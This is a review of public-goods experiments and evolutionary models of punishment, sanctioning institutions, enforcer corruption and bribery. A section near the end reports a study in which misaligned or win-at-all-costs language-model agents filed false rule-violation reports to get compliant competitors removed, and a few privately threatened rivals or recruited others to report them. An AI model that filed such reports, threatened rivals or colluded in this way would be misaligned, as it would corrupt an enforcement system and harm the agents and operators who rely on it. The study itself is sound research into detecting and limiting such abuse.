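| Average payoff of free-riders, round 1 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Average contribution, all rounds | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| Participants choosing it, round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |

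(Free-riders here are players who contributed 5 units or fewer.)

Most people avoided the sanctioning institution at first, and free-riders in the sanction-free institution earned the most in round 1. More people copied them in round 2, but their payoffs then fell as they ran out of contributors to exploit. In the sanctioning institution, 13% of all participants contributed heavily and punished those who didn't. From round 5 onwards, high contributors there earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free institution, and people moved to the sanctioning institution. By the last round, contributions under sanctions averaged 19.4 out of 20.

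About 80% of those who switched to the sanctioning institution raised their contribution, and 27% went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. The punishers' disadvantage also shrank, as Boyd and his co-authors had predicted. By the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't.

The follow-up experiments tested rewards and punishments separately. An institution with only punishment did as well as the original, while one with only rewards began fairly well and then declined. When new participants first read about earlier results, more of them joined the punishing institution at the start, and they reached full contribution sooner and lost less to punishment before then.

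Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the team had set in advance. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions didn't reappear. Between 53% and 69% of players chose them in the first round, although in every city those players earned less at first than players without sanctions. By the final round, the share choosing sanctions ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. In Oxford and Warsaw, average payoffs in that round were still not significantly higher with sanctions than without. In Valencia, many players moved to the sanctioning institution but contributed only about 11 units. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to places with other cultural traditions. They also kept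 the original payoffs, so a less effective fine might produce a different result.

Henrich calls the 2006 result a demonstration of cultural group selection. That is fair if the term covers people moving towards institutions whose members earn more. But the experiment does not provide evidence about genetic selection or the long-run effects of selection, because nobody reproduced, no strategy died out, and the experimenters kept both institutions open throughout. The first punishers also came to the experiment already willing to punish.

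Even in the short run, payoffs explain only part of what happened. Under sanctions, it was most profitable to contribute and leave punishing to others, yet 63% of newcomers punished immediately after they moved. Gürerk attributes this to conformity, which Henrich and Boyd added to their model. Without the initial punishers or the conformists, a population of agents might have a sanctioning institution in which nobody sanctions anyone. Researchers have since given language-model agents the same choice.

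Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished free-riders more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish contributors more. This is consistent with cultural group selection, though the experiment shows how people respond to rivalry and did not test which groups win. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, followed chains of groups of ten students, with each group representing a generation. Punishment worked better when more members joined in. Later generations learned to coordinate it from the previous group's written advice or from members who returned, and groups did not have to out-earn others to pass on their experience.

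### Founding an institution

In most of these experiments, people chose between ready-made institutions. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players create the institution, as trade unions and employers' associations do when they set up arbitration boards to police their own members. In theory, an institution can be worth founding even if it binds only some of the group. In the five-agent game used earlier, four agents who bind themselves to contribute earn 1.4 each before any running costs, compared with 0 without the institution. The fifth agent, who stays outside the institution, earns 2.4.

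Players did form institutions, which raised both contributions and the group's welfare, but Kosfeld and colleagues report that success was not guaranteed. Players were reluctant to form an institution while somebody stayed outside, even when a partial one would have been profitable. In the 2006 version of the paper, Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that standard theory leaves out the principles that guided the players. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would accept the 1.4, so selection based on payoffs might produce partial institutions more readily than people do. Outsiders would then earn more than members and therefore be copied.

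Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let people move freely between institutions and gave members a chance to agree on what each should contribute. Peer punishment then raised welfare quickly and with little punishment. Without the chance to agree, it was less efficient, and most people preferred to leave punishment to an elected judge. When all the institutions were available, people rejected the form of peer punishment that had no prior agreement, which is the form that most experiments and nearly all the models use.

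Groups that vote on their rules also often choose sanctions, and voting can lead to stricter rules than free movement does, as in the experiment by Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues. But somebody has to organise the vote and enforce the result, so a group that can hold one has already solved part of the problem of establishing a sanctioning institution.

### Is there costly punishment outside the laboratory?

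Guala (2010; final version 2012) accepts that costly punishment raises contributions in experiments but disputes that it explains cooperation outside them. In his reading of the ethnographic and historical record, communities that manage shared resources well rarely depend on individuals who punish at a loss. Their institutions keep people dealing with one another indefinitely and let them impose sanctions at almost no loss to themselves.

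Powers and Lehmann take examples from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Several Japanese villages used common funds to hire monitors for their shared land, and a monitor who caught an offender could demand money and sake. In Spanish irrigation communities, guards kept a third of each fine. Villagers could quickly replace a monitor who did the job badly. Enforcers in such communities benefit from enforcing, so group selection isn't needed to explain why they do it.

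One reply to the complaint that field workers seldom see punishment is that effective punishment should be hard to observe. By the end of the 2006 experiment there was little left to punish, and someone who saw only the final rounds might have concluded that sanctions played no part. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't show that punishing would leave the punishers worse off.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles partly accommodate Guala's view, since the punishers in their model act only together and only when punishing is worthwhile. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd added field evidence in 2011 from the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid neighbouring groups without any central authority. Men who desert or hang back risk a beating from others of their age group, even though raiding parties include many people who are neither relatives nor close associates. Carrying out the punishment is sometimes unpleasant,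 but the community discusses the case first and shares the burden.

Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, directly tested why people punish. They looked for situations in which someone who punishes to uphold a group's norms would behave differently from someone who punishes to gain more from their own dealings with others. Wherever the predictions differed, participants behaved like someone punishing for their own gain. If that holds generally, the punishers who made the sanctioning institution succeed in 2006 may have been inclined to punish because of personal dealings with lasting partners, and competition between groups would have spread that inclination without creating it.

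## Does punishment leave a group better off?

Selection acts on payoffs, and sanctions can raise contributions while lowering payoffs. Suppose that in the same five-agent game, two agents contribute and three free-ride when there is no punishment. The contributors earn 0.2 each and the free-riders 1.2 each, so the group earns 4. Now suppose agents can impose fines, each of which takes 1 from the target and 0.3 from the punisher. One free-rider starts contributing to avoid being fined, and all three contributors fine the two remaining free-riders. The extra contribution raises the group's total by 2, but the six fines take 6 from the free-riders and 1.8 from the punishers, leaving the group with −1.8.

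Each extra contribution adds 2 to the total and each fine destroys 1.3, so one extra contribution makes up for about one and a half fines. A punishment fund has to produce more extra contributions to leave the group better off, because its fees are due even when there is nobody to punish.

Punishment leaves the group slightly better off if the two offenders respond to the fines by contributing in the second round. The group then earns 10 in that round instead of 4, which brings its total over the two rounds to 8.2, compared with 8 without punishment. Whether punishment benefits a group therefore depends largely on how quickly offenders respond and how long the group stays together.

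### The founding experiments

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to the public good paid each member 0.4 tokens. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members at random every round.

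Players punished each other by assigning points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30. The screen listed the other members in a new order each time, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular person for something done in an earlier round.

| | Groups changed every round | Groups stayed together |
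|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Final-round contribution without punishment | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Final-round contribution with punishment | 12.3 | 18.2 |
| Rounds in which punishment raised group earnings | 9 and 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Effect on group earnings in the final round | about +10% | about +20% |

Punishment lowered earnings at first in both kinds of group. Earnings then recovered, partly because players who were punished began to contribute more. In the groups that stayed together, players fined for contributing less than the full amount contributed more in the next round 89% of the time. Contributions without punishment were also falling, which lowered the earnings that punishment was compared against.

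Even in the final round, punishment used up much of the gain it produced. That round's contributions would have raised earnings by about 41% in the stable groups and 30% in the changing ones if nobody had fined anyone. The actual gain was half of that in the stable groups and a third of that in the changing ones.

Fehr and Gächter published a stricter test in 2002. Participants played six rounds with punishment and six without, in groups arranged so that nobody met the same person twice. Contributions again fell without punishment and rose with it. Punishers gained nothing from reforming a free-rider, because only strangers would benefit from that player's later contributions. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free-riders, a motive that selection on an agent's own payoff would not produce.

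### Ten rounds or fifty

Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that groups often lost money in these experiments because the games were too short. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes their test, in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three and knew whether their game would last 10 rounds or 50. Each contributed token paid half a token to every member, and a punisher could give up 1 token to make another member lose 3.

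In the ten-round games, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens per player per round. This should have added 1.8 tokens to earnings, but earnings fell by 4.7, so fines and the punishers' own losses must have used up 6.5. In the fifty-round games, contributions rose by 9.6 tokens, which should have added 4.8 to earnings. Earnings rose by about 3, so punishment used up less than 2.

Players' expectations also explain part of the difference. Those who expected 50 rounds contributed more and punished less during their first ten rounds than those who expected only ten. They were planning ahead, which agents that only copy successful neighbours can't do. Earnings also dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no future cooperation to protect.

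Dreber, Rand and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion the same year in *Winners don't punish*. They had 104 people play a repeated game in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate, giving up 1 unit so that the partner received 2 (or 3, in a second version), or defect, taking 1 unit from the partner. In some sessions, players could also punish, giving up 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

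In the first version, the option to punish raised cooperation from 21.2% of moves to 52.4%. Each cooperative move adds 1 unit to the pair's total, so the increase added about 0.31 units per move. But 7.6% of moves were punishments, and each destroyed 5 units, for a loss of 0.38 units per move. In the second version, the gain was 0.33 and the loss 0.29. The difference in average payoff was not statistically significant in either version.

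The players who punished most tended to earn least, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. Bad luck with partners probably doesn't explain this, because when a partner defected, the high earners usually defected in return, while the low earners punished.

Both results can hold because Gächter and colleagues compared groups that could punish with groups that couldn't, whereas Dreber and colleagues ranked people who all had the option. A group can gain from having punishers even though the punishers earn less than its other members.

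The games also differed in ways that made punishment less useful to Dreber's players. An encounter lasted a little over three rounds on average, a player who punished gave up the chance to cooperate or defect in that round, and the punished player could retaliate in the next. Defecting was also a good substitute for punishment, because in a pair it hurts only the offender and earns the defector a unit. In a larger group, a member who stops contributing also hurts everyone who was doing their share.

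Group selection can favor punishment only if punishment raises a group's average payoff. Gächter and colleagues, in a passage quoted by the magazine Reason, took their fifty-round result as support for group selection, while Dreber and colleagues took theirs as evidence against it. Each result applies mainly to groups whose members play under conditions similar to those in the experiment.

### Feuds and mistakes

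Even in a long game, punishment may not leave a group better off if punished players can retaliate. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which 30 groups of four played for 30 rounds. Ten groups could not punish. Ten had one anonymous chance to punish in each round. In the other ten, players could see who had fined whom and could keep fining for as long as anyone wanted to and had the money.

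In the second half of the game, players in groups without punishment earned 22.7 units a round. Those with a single chance to punish earned 27.7, which confirms the long-run gain. Those with open-ended punishment earned 24.3, not significantly more than players without punishment. Contributions were fairly similar under the two kinds of punishment, at 14.8 out of 20 with a single chance and 12.5 with open-ended punishment, but fining used up about 1.2 units per player in the single-chance version and 3.2 in the open-ended one. Some groups got into feuds, and their spending on punishment didn't decline. With only ten groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain from open-ended punishment.

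Punishment can also leave a group worse off in the long run when its members have inaccurate information about who contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) compared long games with accurate and inaccurate information about contributions. When the information was accurate, heavier fines raised both contributions and average earnings. When it was inaccurate, a fine of the usual strength lowered earnings even in the long run, and a very severe fine left them at about the same level as no punishment. Most of the evolutionary models assume that agents know exactly who free-rode.

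### When punishment helps

Most of these experiments varied one or two features and held everything else fixed, so they can't show which features matter most. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, number of rounds, the return on contributions, the terms of punishment and whether players could chat. The study, which *Science* published in April 2026, collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people recruited online.

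It covered 360 conditions in 180 pairs. The two games in each pair were identical except that players could punish in only one. The first 160 pairs were spread thinly over the range of possible games, mostly with a single run of each condition. The other 20 tested whether patterns from the first set held up, using new, randomly chosen settings and 8 to 12 runs of each condition.

To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues put earnings on a common scale. A group scores 0 if it earns as much as it would with no contributions, and 1 if it earns as much as it would with full contributions from everyone and no punishment or rewards. In the example at the start of this section, punishment lowers the group's score from 0.4 to −0.18.

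On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered the earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63. In the 20 new pairs, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, although the fall in the score was not quite statistically significant.

The averages combine settings with very different results. In the first set of games, the estimated effect of punishment ranged from a 43% gain in score (from 0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% loss (from 0.78 to 0.44), though Alsobay and colleagues had to pool similar settings to get these estimates. In the more precise second set, the effects ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. Even this range probably overstates the true differences, because the most extreme of 20 noisy estimates partly reflect chance. The researchers estimated that a little over a third of the variation reflected real differences between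 settings.

They then fitted a statistical model that uses the features of the game and the earnings without punishment to predict a group's earnings with punishment. To see how much the model relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on earnings under punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Positive |
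| Money starts in the common pot, and players withdraw it | 18% | Positive if they can withdraw any amount, negative if they must choose all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Positive only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward one another | 4.6% | Positive |
| Size of the fine relative to the punisher's loss | About 0% | Negligible |

Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what members should contribute and coordinate who punishes, which reduces arbitrary fines and revenge. This fits the experiment by Fehr and Williams, where peer punishment worked much better once members could agree on a standard. Such agreement may also explain why longer games helped only groups that could chat, since a group that has agreed on a norm can benefit from it for more rounds.

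Longer games helped less when players could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues didn't test why, but suggest that people may lose interest in enforcing a norm when they see others earning more by ignoring it. Payoff-biased imitation has the same effect more directly, because agents copy whoever earns more.

The result for the size of the fine is surprising because Egas and Riedl found, in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, that cooperation broke down when punishing was expensive or did little damage. The two findings may be compatible, since a heavier fine deters more free-riding but also destroys more earnings each time someone imposes it. Contributions could then depend on the fine much more than earnings do. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have learned the wrong pattern for the size of the fine.

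Experts predicted the results poorly. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games, and 500 laypeople to forecast average earnings under punishment in the 20 new settings. Relative to a baseline of always guessing the average from the first set, the statistical model explained 53% of the variation, the academics' combined forecast 2%, and the laypeople's 5%. None of the 553 individuals predicted better than the model. The size of the model's lead is uncertain because there were only 20 settings, but there is no sign that knowing the literature helped.

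Punishment paid off in the longer games run by Gächter and colleagues and by Engelmann and Nikiforakis, even though neither study let players chat. The difference from the online experiment may lie in how well groups did without punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis's players scored only about 0.22 on the same scale in the second half of the game, and anonymous punishment raised this to 0.64. The online players already scored 0.71 without punishment, so it could add much less to their score while still destroying just as much. Populations under payoff-driven selection tend to end up near 0 without punishment, so they have more to gain from a working regime than the online players did, but they lack those players' initial willingness to contribute.

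Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of a large gap between these games and real settings. He recommends running the same kind of experiment in the setting the decision will affect. That advice applies at least as well to AI agents.

### Enforcing a harmful project

In the cases so far, contributing has always been good for the group. In a 2017 experiment by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, each contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. Players still contributed more when they could punish one another, and their groups earned less as a result. In a second experiment, most participants considered it socially inappropriate to contribute nothing, even though that was best for everyone.

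Suppose the multiplier in the five-agent game is 0.75. Niranjani and colleagues tested this value, and their evolved rules still demanded full contributions. An agent saves 0.85 by withholding its unit, so a single fine of 1 makes contributing the better choice. If everyone obeys, nobody has to impose a fine, and each agent loses 0.25 a round. A designer who measured only contributions and fines would see perfect compliance with no fines and miss this loss. Learning agents, too, can come to enforce rules that serve no purpose.

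### Which regimes selection would keep

Whether a regime survives selection depends on whom agents compare themselves with, and over how many rounds. In the example at the start, the three punishers ended the first round with 0.2 each, and the two free-riders they fined ended with −1.2 each. Agents that compare payoffs only within their own group would copy the punishers, even though punishment cut the group's total from 4 to −1.8. If they compared payoffs across groups, they would copy the free-riders in the group without punishment, who earned 1.2 each.

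The table shows how the totals change if the fined agents contribute from the second round on and the other group continues as before.

| Total payoff after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with punishment | −1.8 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Group without punishment | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Punisher | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Free-rider in the group without punishment | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

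If whole groups compete on their total payoff, punishment is at a disadvantage after one round and ahead after two. If individual agents copy one another across groups, punishment needs three rounds to get ahead. More rounds don't help punishers catch up with a contributor in their own group who doesn't punish. If the other two punishers' fines alone were enough to reform the offenders, a contributor who left the fining to them would have kept the 0.6 that each of them gave up, and would have stayed 0.6 ahead of them however many rounds were played.

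Selection would therefore discard punishment if it scored groups like those of Gächter and colleagues after ten rounds, but keep it if it scored them after fifty. Selection between groups should also favour punishment where members can agree on a standard, identify offenders reliably and stay together long enough to benefit from reforming them. It should eliminate punishment where fines lead to feuds, often fall on the wrong agent, or are often imposed on contributors, as in some of the societies studied by Herrmann and colleagues.

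Punishers do worse under selection between individuals, especially when agents meet in pairs and can stop cooperating with an offender. Under this kind of selection, even a regime that makes its group much richer needs another way to offset the punishers' losses, such as second-order fines or a reputation that brings them help.

Scoring groups on contributions instead of net payoff would remove the selection pressure against wasteful punishment. The average regime in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues would score well despite leaving its members poorer, and so would the harmful project that Abbink's players enforced.

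## What keeps enforcers from abusing their power?

In Sigmund and colleagues' model, members pay into a punishment fund that automatically fines every offender the right amount. In practice, an agent with its own payoff has to decide who has offended and impose the fine. It could take bribes, spare its allies or fine its rivals. If agents copy the enforcers who earn the most, these practices will spread wherever they earn more than honest enforcement.

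An enforcer may spare its allies even without a bribe, because punishing copies of itself less raises the average payoff of its own strategy. Most of the research, however, is about bribery.

### Buying off a punishment fund

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds bribery to the game by Sigmund and colleagues, with second-order fines in force. Pool-punishers still pay 0.7 into the fund. A new type, the corruptor, contributes nothing to the pot and pays the fund 0.35 to avoid punishment. If all five agents share the pot, a corruptor among four pool-punishers receives 2.4 and keeps 2.05 after the bribe. Pool-punishers in other groups earn 1.3, so agents copy the corruptor. Peer punishers don't take bribes, and four of them would fine the same corruptor 2.8 in total, leaving it with −0.75.

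Without corruptors, pool-punishers take over for good. With corruptors, the result depends on how heavily the fund fines everyone who hasn't paid into it.

| Long-run share, population of 100 | Lenient fund | Severe fund | Severe fund, hybrids possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% | 0% |
| Pool-punishers | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Hybrid punishers | – | – | 96% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% | 1% |
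| Free-riders | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| Abstainers | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Contributors who don't punish | 1% | 3% | 0% |

Under a lenient fund, corruptors undermine the pool-punishers, and the population eventually reaches peer punishment, which it leaves only by drift. A severe fund drives out the peer punishers, the only agents still fining corruptors, and so keeps the population from reaching peer punishment. About 95% of agents contribute under the lenient fund, compared with 49% under the severe one.

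The "severe" setting is extreme here. In a population of 100, any two agents have a 4 in 99 chance of sharing a group of five. The first pool-punisher displaces peer punishers only if 4/99 of the fine exceeds the fee of 0.7, so the fine must be above 17.3, more than eight times what an agent earns when everyone contributes. But in a sample simulation with some exploration, cooperation had already deteriorated at a fine of 7.

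Hybrid punishers pay into the fund and also fine offenders themselves. They escape the fund's fines and still deter corruptors, so they can dominate even under a severe fund. When nobody offends, they earn the same as pool-punishers, so the population can drift towards relying on the fund alone. Abdallah and colleagues suggest fining members who pay their fees but don't punish offenders themselves, much as some countries fine people who avoid jury duty. Hybrids also pay the fee every round, as pool-punishers do, so they end up poorer than peer punishers under a lenient fund, even though contributions are similar.

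In this model, every bribe is accepted automatically and goes into the fund, so no agent receives the money. Peers fine agents who pay bribes, but there is no official to fine. The model therefore can't show whether honest enforcers would survive.

### Umpires with a living to earn

*Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models enforcers (umpires) as a separate population from the players. Two players meet under an umpire, and each can give up 0.5 so that the other gains 1. Both pay the umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines a free-rider 2, but a corrupt one takes a bribe of 0.2 instead. Two contributors earn 0.3 each. Under a corrupt umpire, a free-rider paired with a contributor earns 0.6, and the contributor loses 0.7.

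Players and umpires each copy successful members of their own group. Since bribes are extra income, corruption would take over if players could do nothing about it. But a player can pay 0.1 to find out whether the umpire is honest, and can then refuse to play, in which case the umpire loses both fees.

This produces a cycle. When all umpires are honest, checking them wastes 0.1, so players stop checking. Corrupt umpires then earn the same as honest ones plus bribes from occasional free-riders, which is enough for corruption to spread. Contributors who don't check start losing money. Once all umpires are corrupt, the players settle at three quarters contributors who check and one quarter free-riders who don't.

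Honest umpires now earn more than corrupt ones. A corrupt umpire earns something only when two free-riders meet, which happens one time in 16, so it averages 0.05 per game. An honest umpire collects its fees every time and earns 0.4. Honest umpires take over, players stop checking again, and the cycle restarts. Honest umpires return only if the price of checking is below the geometric mean of what an honest and a corrupt umpire earn from one client, which is about 0.28 here.

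In a simulation with 50 players and 10 umpires, honest umpires were about twice as common as corrupt ones over time. When exploration is very rare and imitation very strong, the theoretical ratio of honest to corrupt umpires is (19*N* + 87)/109, where *N* is the number of umpires. The sizes of the fine and the bribe don't affect this ratio, as long as the incentives stay the same. In larger populations with more exploration and weaker selection, corruption can settle at a constant level instead of cycling. A single umpire that always does whatever currently earns it the most also produces a cycle.

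Players who skip the check free-ride on those whose checks keep umpires honest. Axelrod's simulated norm had the same weakness, because agents stopped enforcing it once offences became rare.

Cooperation can survive corrupt enforcers. If enforcers punish others but free-ride themselves, what they gain by free-riding can make up for what they lose by punishing. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) found that small payments from contributors to punishers could destabilise this arrangement. Punishers who also contributed then spread, and the resulting societies were stable and better off. An enforcer's pay may matter as much as the penalties it faces.

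### Bribing a leader

An umpire loses income when clients leave, but players often can't leave an authority that governs their whole group. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna, Patrick Francois and colleagues published in 2017. In Canada, 274 people played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. In each round, one randomly chosen player became the leader and could spend tax money on fining others. In some versions, players could also offer the leader some of their 10 points, and the leader could then accept each player's offer, fine that player or do nothing.

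When each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every member, the leader gained 3 points from a player who contributed all 10, which was less than a bribe of 4 points. Leaders therefore had a stronger incentive to fine people for not bribing them than for not contributing.

The option to bribe lowered contributions by 25%. The experiment also compared strong leaders, who took 3 points from a player per tax point, with weak leaders, who took 1. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. When contributions brought a low return, strong leaders raised contributions if bribery was impossible and lowered them if it was possible.

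The experimenters then tried two forms of transparency. Partial transparency showed players what the leader had contributed. Full transparency also showed all contributions and bribes anonymously, along with the leader's response to each. The table gives the changes in contributions, in standard deviations.

| | Effect of allowing bribes | Then adding partial transparency | Then adding full transparency |
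|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency undid most of the damage from bribery when leaders were strong. When leaders were weak and returns were low, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency backfired. Muthukrishna argues that players learned how little leaders contributed and took this as the norm. Without a norm against bribery, or a leader strong enough to enforce contributions, people who see information about bribes mainly learn how large a bribe usually is.

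Payoff-biased imitation, in which agents copy whoever earns most, could make abuse by enforcers worse. If bribery pays, agents that can see who earns most will copy it, so transparency would help only if something else had already made honesty more profitable.

Players who had lived in more corrupt countries were also somewhat more likely to accept bribes as leaders, even though everyone faced the same incentives.

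### False reports among AI agents

Ordinary members can also abuse power when an institution relies on their reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with language-model agents in three competitive environments. In the first, 16 to 64 agents wrote advertisements and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, 16 to 64 agents competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished a shared lake whose stock regrew after each round but could collapse if overfished.

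Each environment had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents could report one another for breaking them. Under the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half of the agents in each population were compliant and half were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced the misaligned agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They trained the compliant agents on good advice and secure code. In separate runs, they instead prompted agents to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also suggested abusing the reports.

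The retrained misaligned agents broke the rules more often and filed mostly false reports in the advertising and chatbot environments. As a result, the simple mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting a competitor to get rid of it. A few used private messages to threaten rivals or recruit others to report them. The main results also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

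In the fishery, the same kind of agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. An advertiser gains from removing any competitor, because even one that follows the rules can take its votes. In the fishery, agents that overfish harm the others more than those that don't, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the actual overfishers. This incentive didn't reliably prevent false reports, however. Agents told only to win at all costs filed so many that most of the fishing population was gone within three rounds.

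To catch false reports, Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model check each one before it was acted on, but a liar could file another in the next round. They then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This deterred liars but also removed compliant agents that had made an honest mistake.

Their most robust mechanism gives each agent a reliability score,

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)},$$

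where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check and *f* the number that failed. When agents report a target, their scores add up, and the check takes place only once the total reaches 2/3. A newcomer starts at 2/3, so it can trigger a check by itself. One failed report halves its score to 1/3, and it then needs support from another agent. A second failure lowers the score to 1/6. Liars stay in the environment, but their reports count for less and less.

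The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from filing accurate reports so that they can get away with false ones. After one failure, an agent needs six accurate reports to get back to 2/3, and after two failures it needs 18. An agent filing 300 reports could make only nine of them false and still end with a score of 2/3, compared with 100 if accurate and false reports had equal weight.

The next table shows how well each mechanism singled out agents that had broken a rule. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns cover the retrained misaligned agents, and the last covers all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

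| Mechanism | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst result of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score, growing penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

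The growing penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. When both removed violators at the same rate, it removed about half as many compliant agents as the simple mechanism. The growing penalty still depends on the model that checks the reports, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that try to fool that model.

The study shows that misaligned agents can exploit an enforcement system, but it doesn't show that selection would produce such agents, because none of the agents in it reproduced, copied one another or received further training on their rewards.

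Selection could plausibly favour false reports because filing one doesn't reduce the reporter's payoff. Suppose 16 advertisers share 64 votes equally, so each gets 4. If one has a rival removed, it gets 4.27 in the next round, while the other 15, including the removed rival, average 3.98. With 64 advertisers, the reporter's lead shrinks to about 0.02 votes but doesn't disappear. Spiteful fines were advantageous only in very small populations because the punisher also lost something. A penalty for false reports imposes a similar loss on the reporter.

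### Comparing the safeguards

Rotating officials has the most direct experimental support. Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* compared fixed pairs of officials and potential bribers with pairs that changed every round. Rotation significantly reduced both bribes and the inefficient decisions they led to. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes but made officials less likely to accept them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to return the favour if the briber was a stranger.

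Rotating officials deters bribery because a briber can't trust an unfamiliar official to keep the bargain. In the experiment with leaders, bribery flourished even though a new leader was drawn each round. This may be because a leader who accepted an offer couldn't also fine the player who made it, so the briber didn't need to trust the leader. Rotation would also do little among AI enforcers that are copies of one model, because a briber that had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the next.

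Reputation can restrain an enforcer only if the enforcer keeps its identity long enough to build a record. In the umpire model, this safeguard works only if players can refuse to deal with a corrupt umpire. If they had to play, corrupt umpires would keep their fees and collect bribes as well. The reliability score in the AI experiment is also a form of reputation, but it works without giving agents the option to refuse because the platform itself gives less weight to unreliable reporters.

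Results from both AI and human settings support audits. Checking reports improved on the simple mechanism in all 12 of the AI settings, and full transparency helped against bribery in three of the four human ones. But audits are hard to sustain once corruption has become rare, because selection then favours players who skip them. Ulf Dieckmann, a co-author of the umpire model, argues in a 2019 statement from IIASA, his research institute, that monitoring must continue even when there seems to be little corruption. A designer could provide random audits from outside the population, so that selection couldn't remove them.

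The chance of discovery also has to be high enough. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) models officials who lose their whole salary if an audit catches them taking a bribe. If dismissed officials keep the bribe, taking one is profitable whenever it exceeds the salary multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a 10% chance, a salary of 1 deters only bribes below 0.1. A higher salary lets the same audits deter larger bribes, but members have to fund it.

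No comparable evidence turned up for appeals. Removal was final in the AI experiment, and Ye and Steinhardt leave a second, more resource-intensive stage of checking to future work. They also suggest temporary suspension, which would make a mistaken sanction less damaging but deter violators less. An appeal should help against honest errors, but it would help against corruption only if the second judge were harder to bribe than the first.

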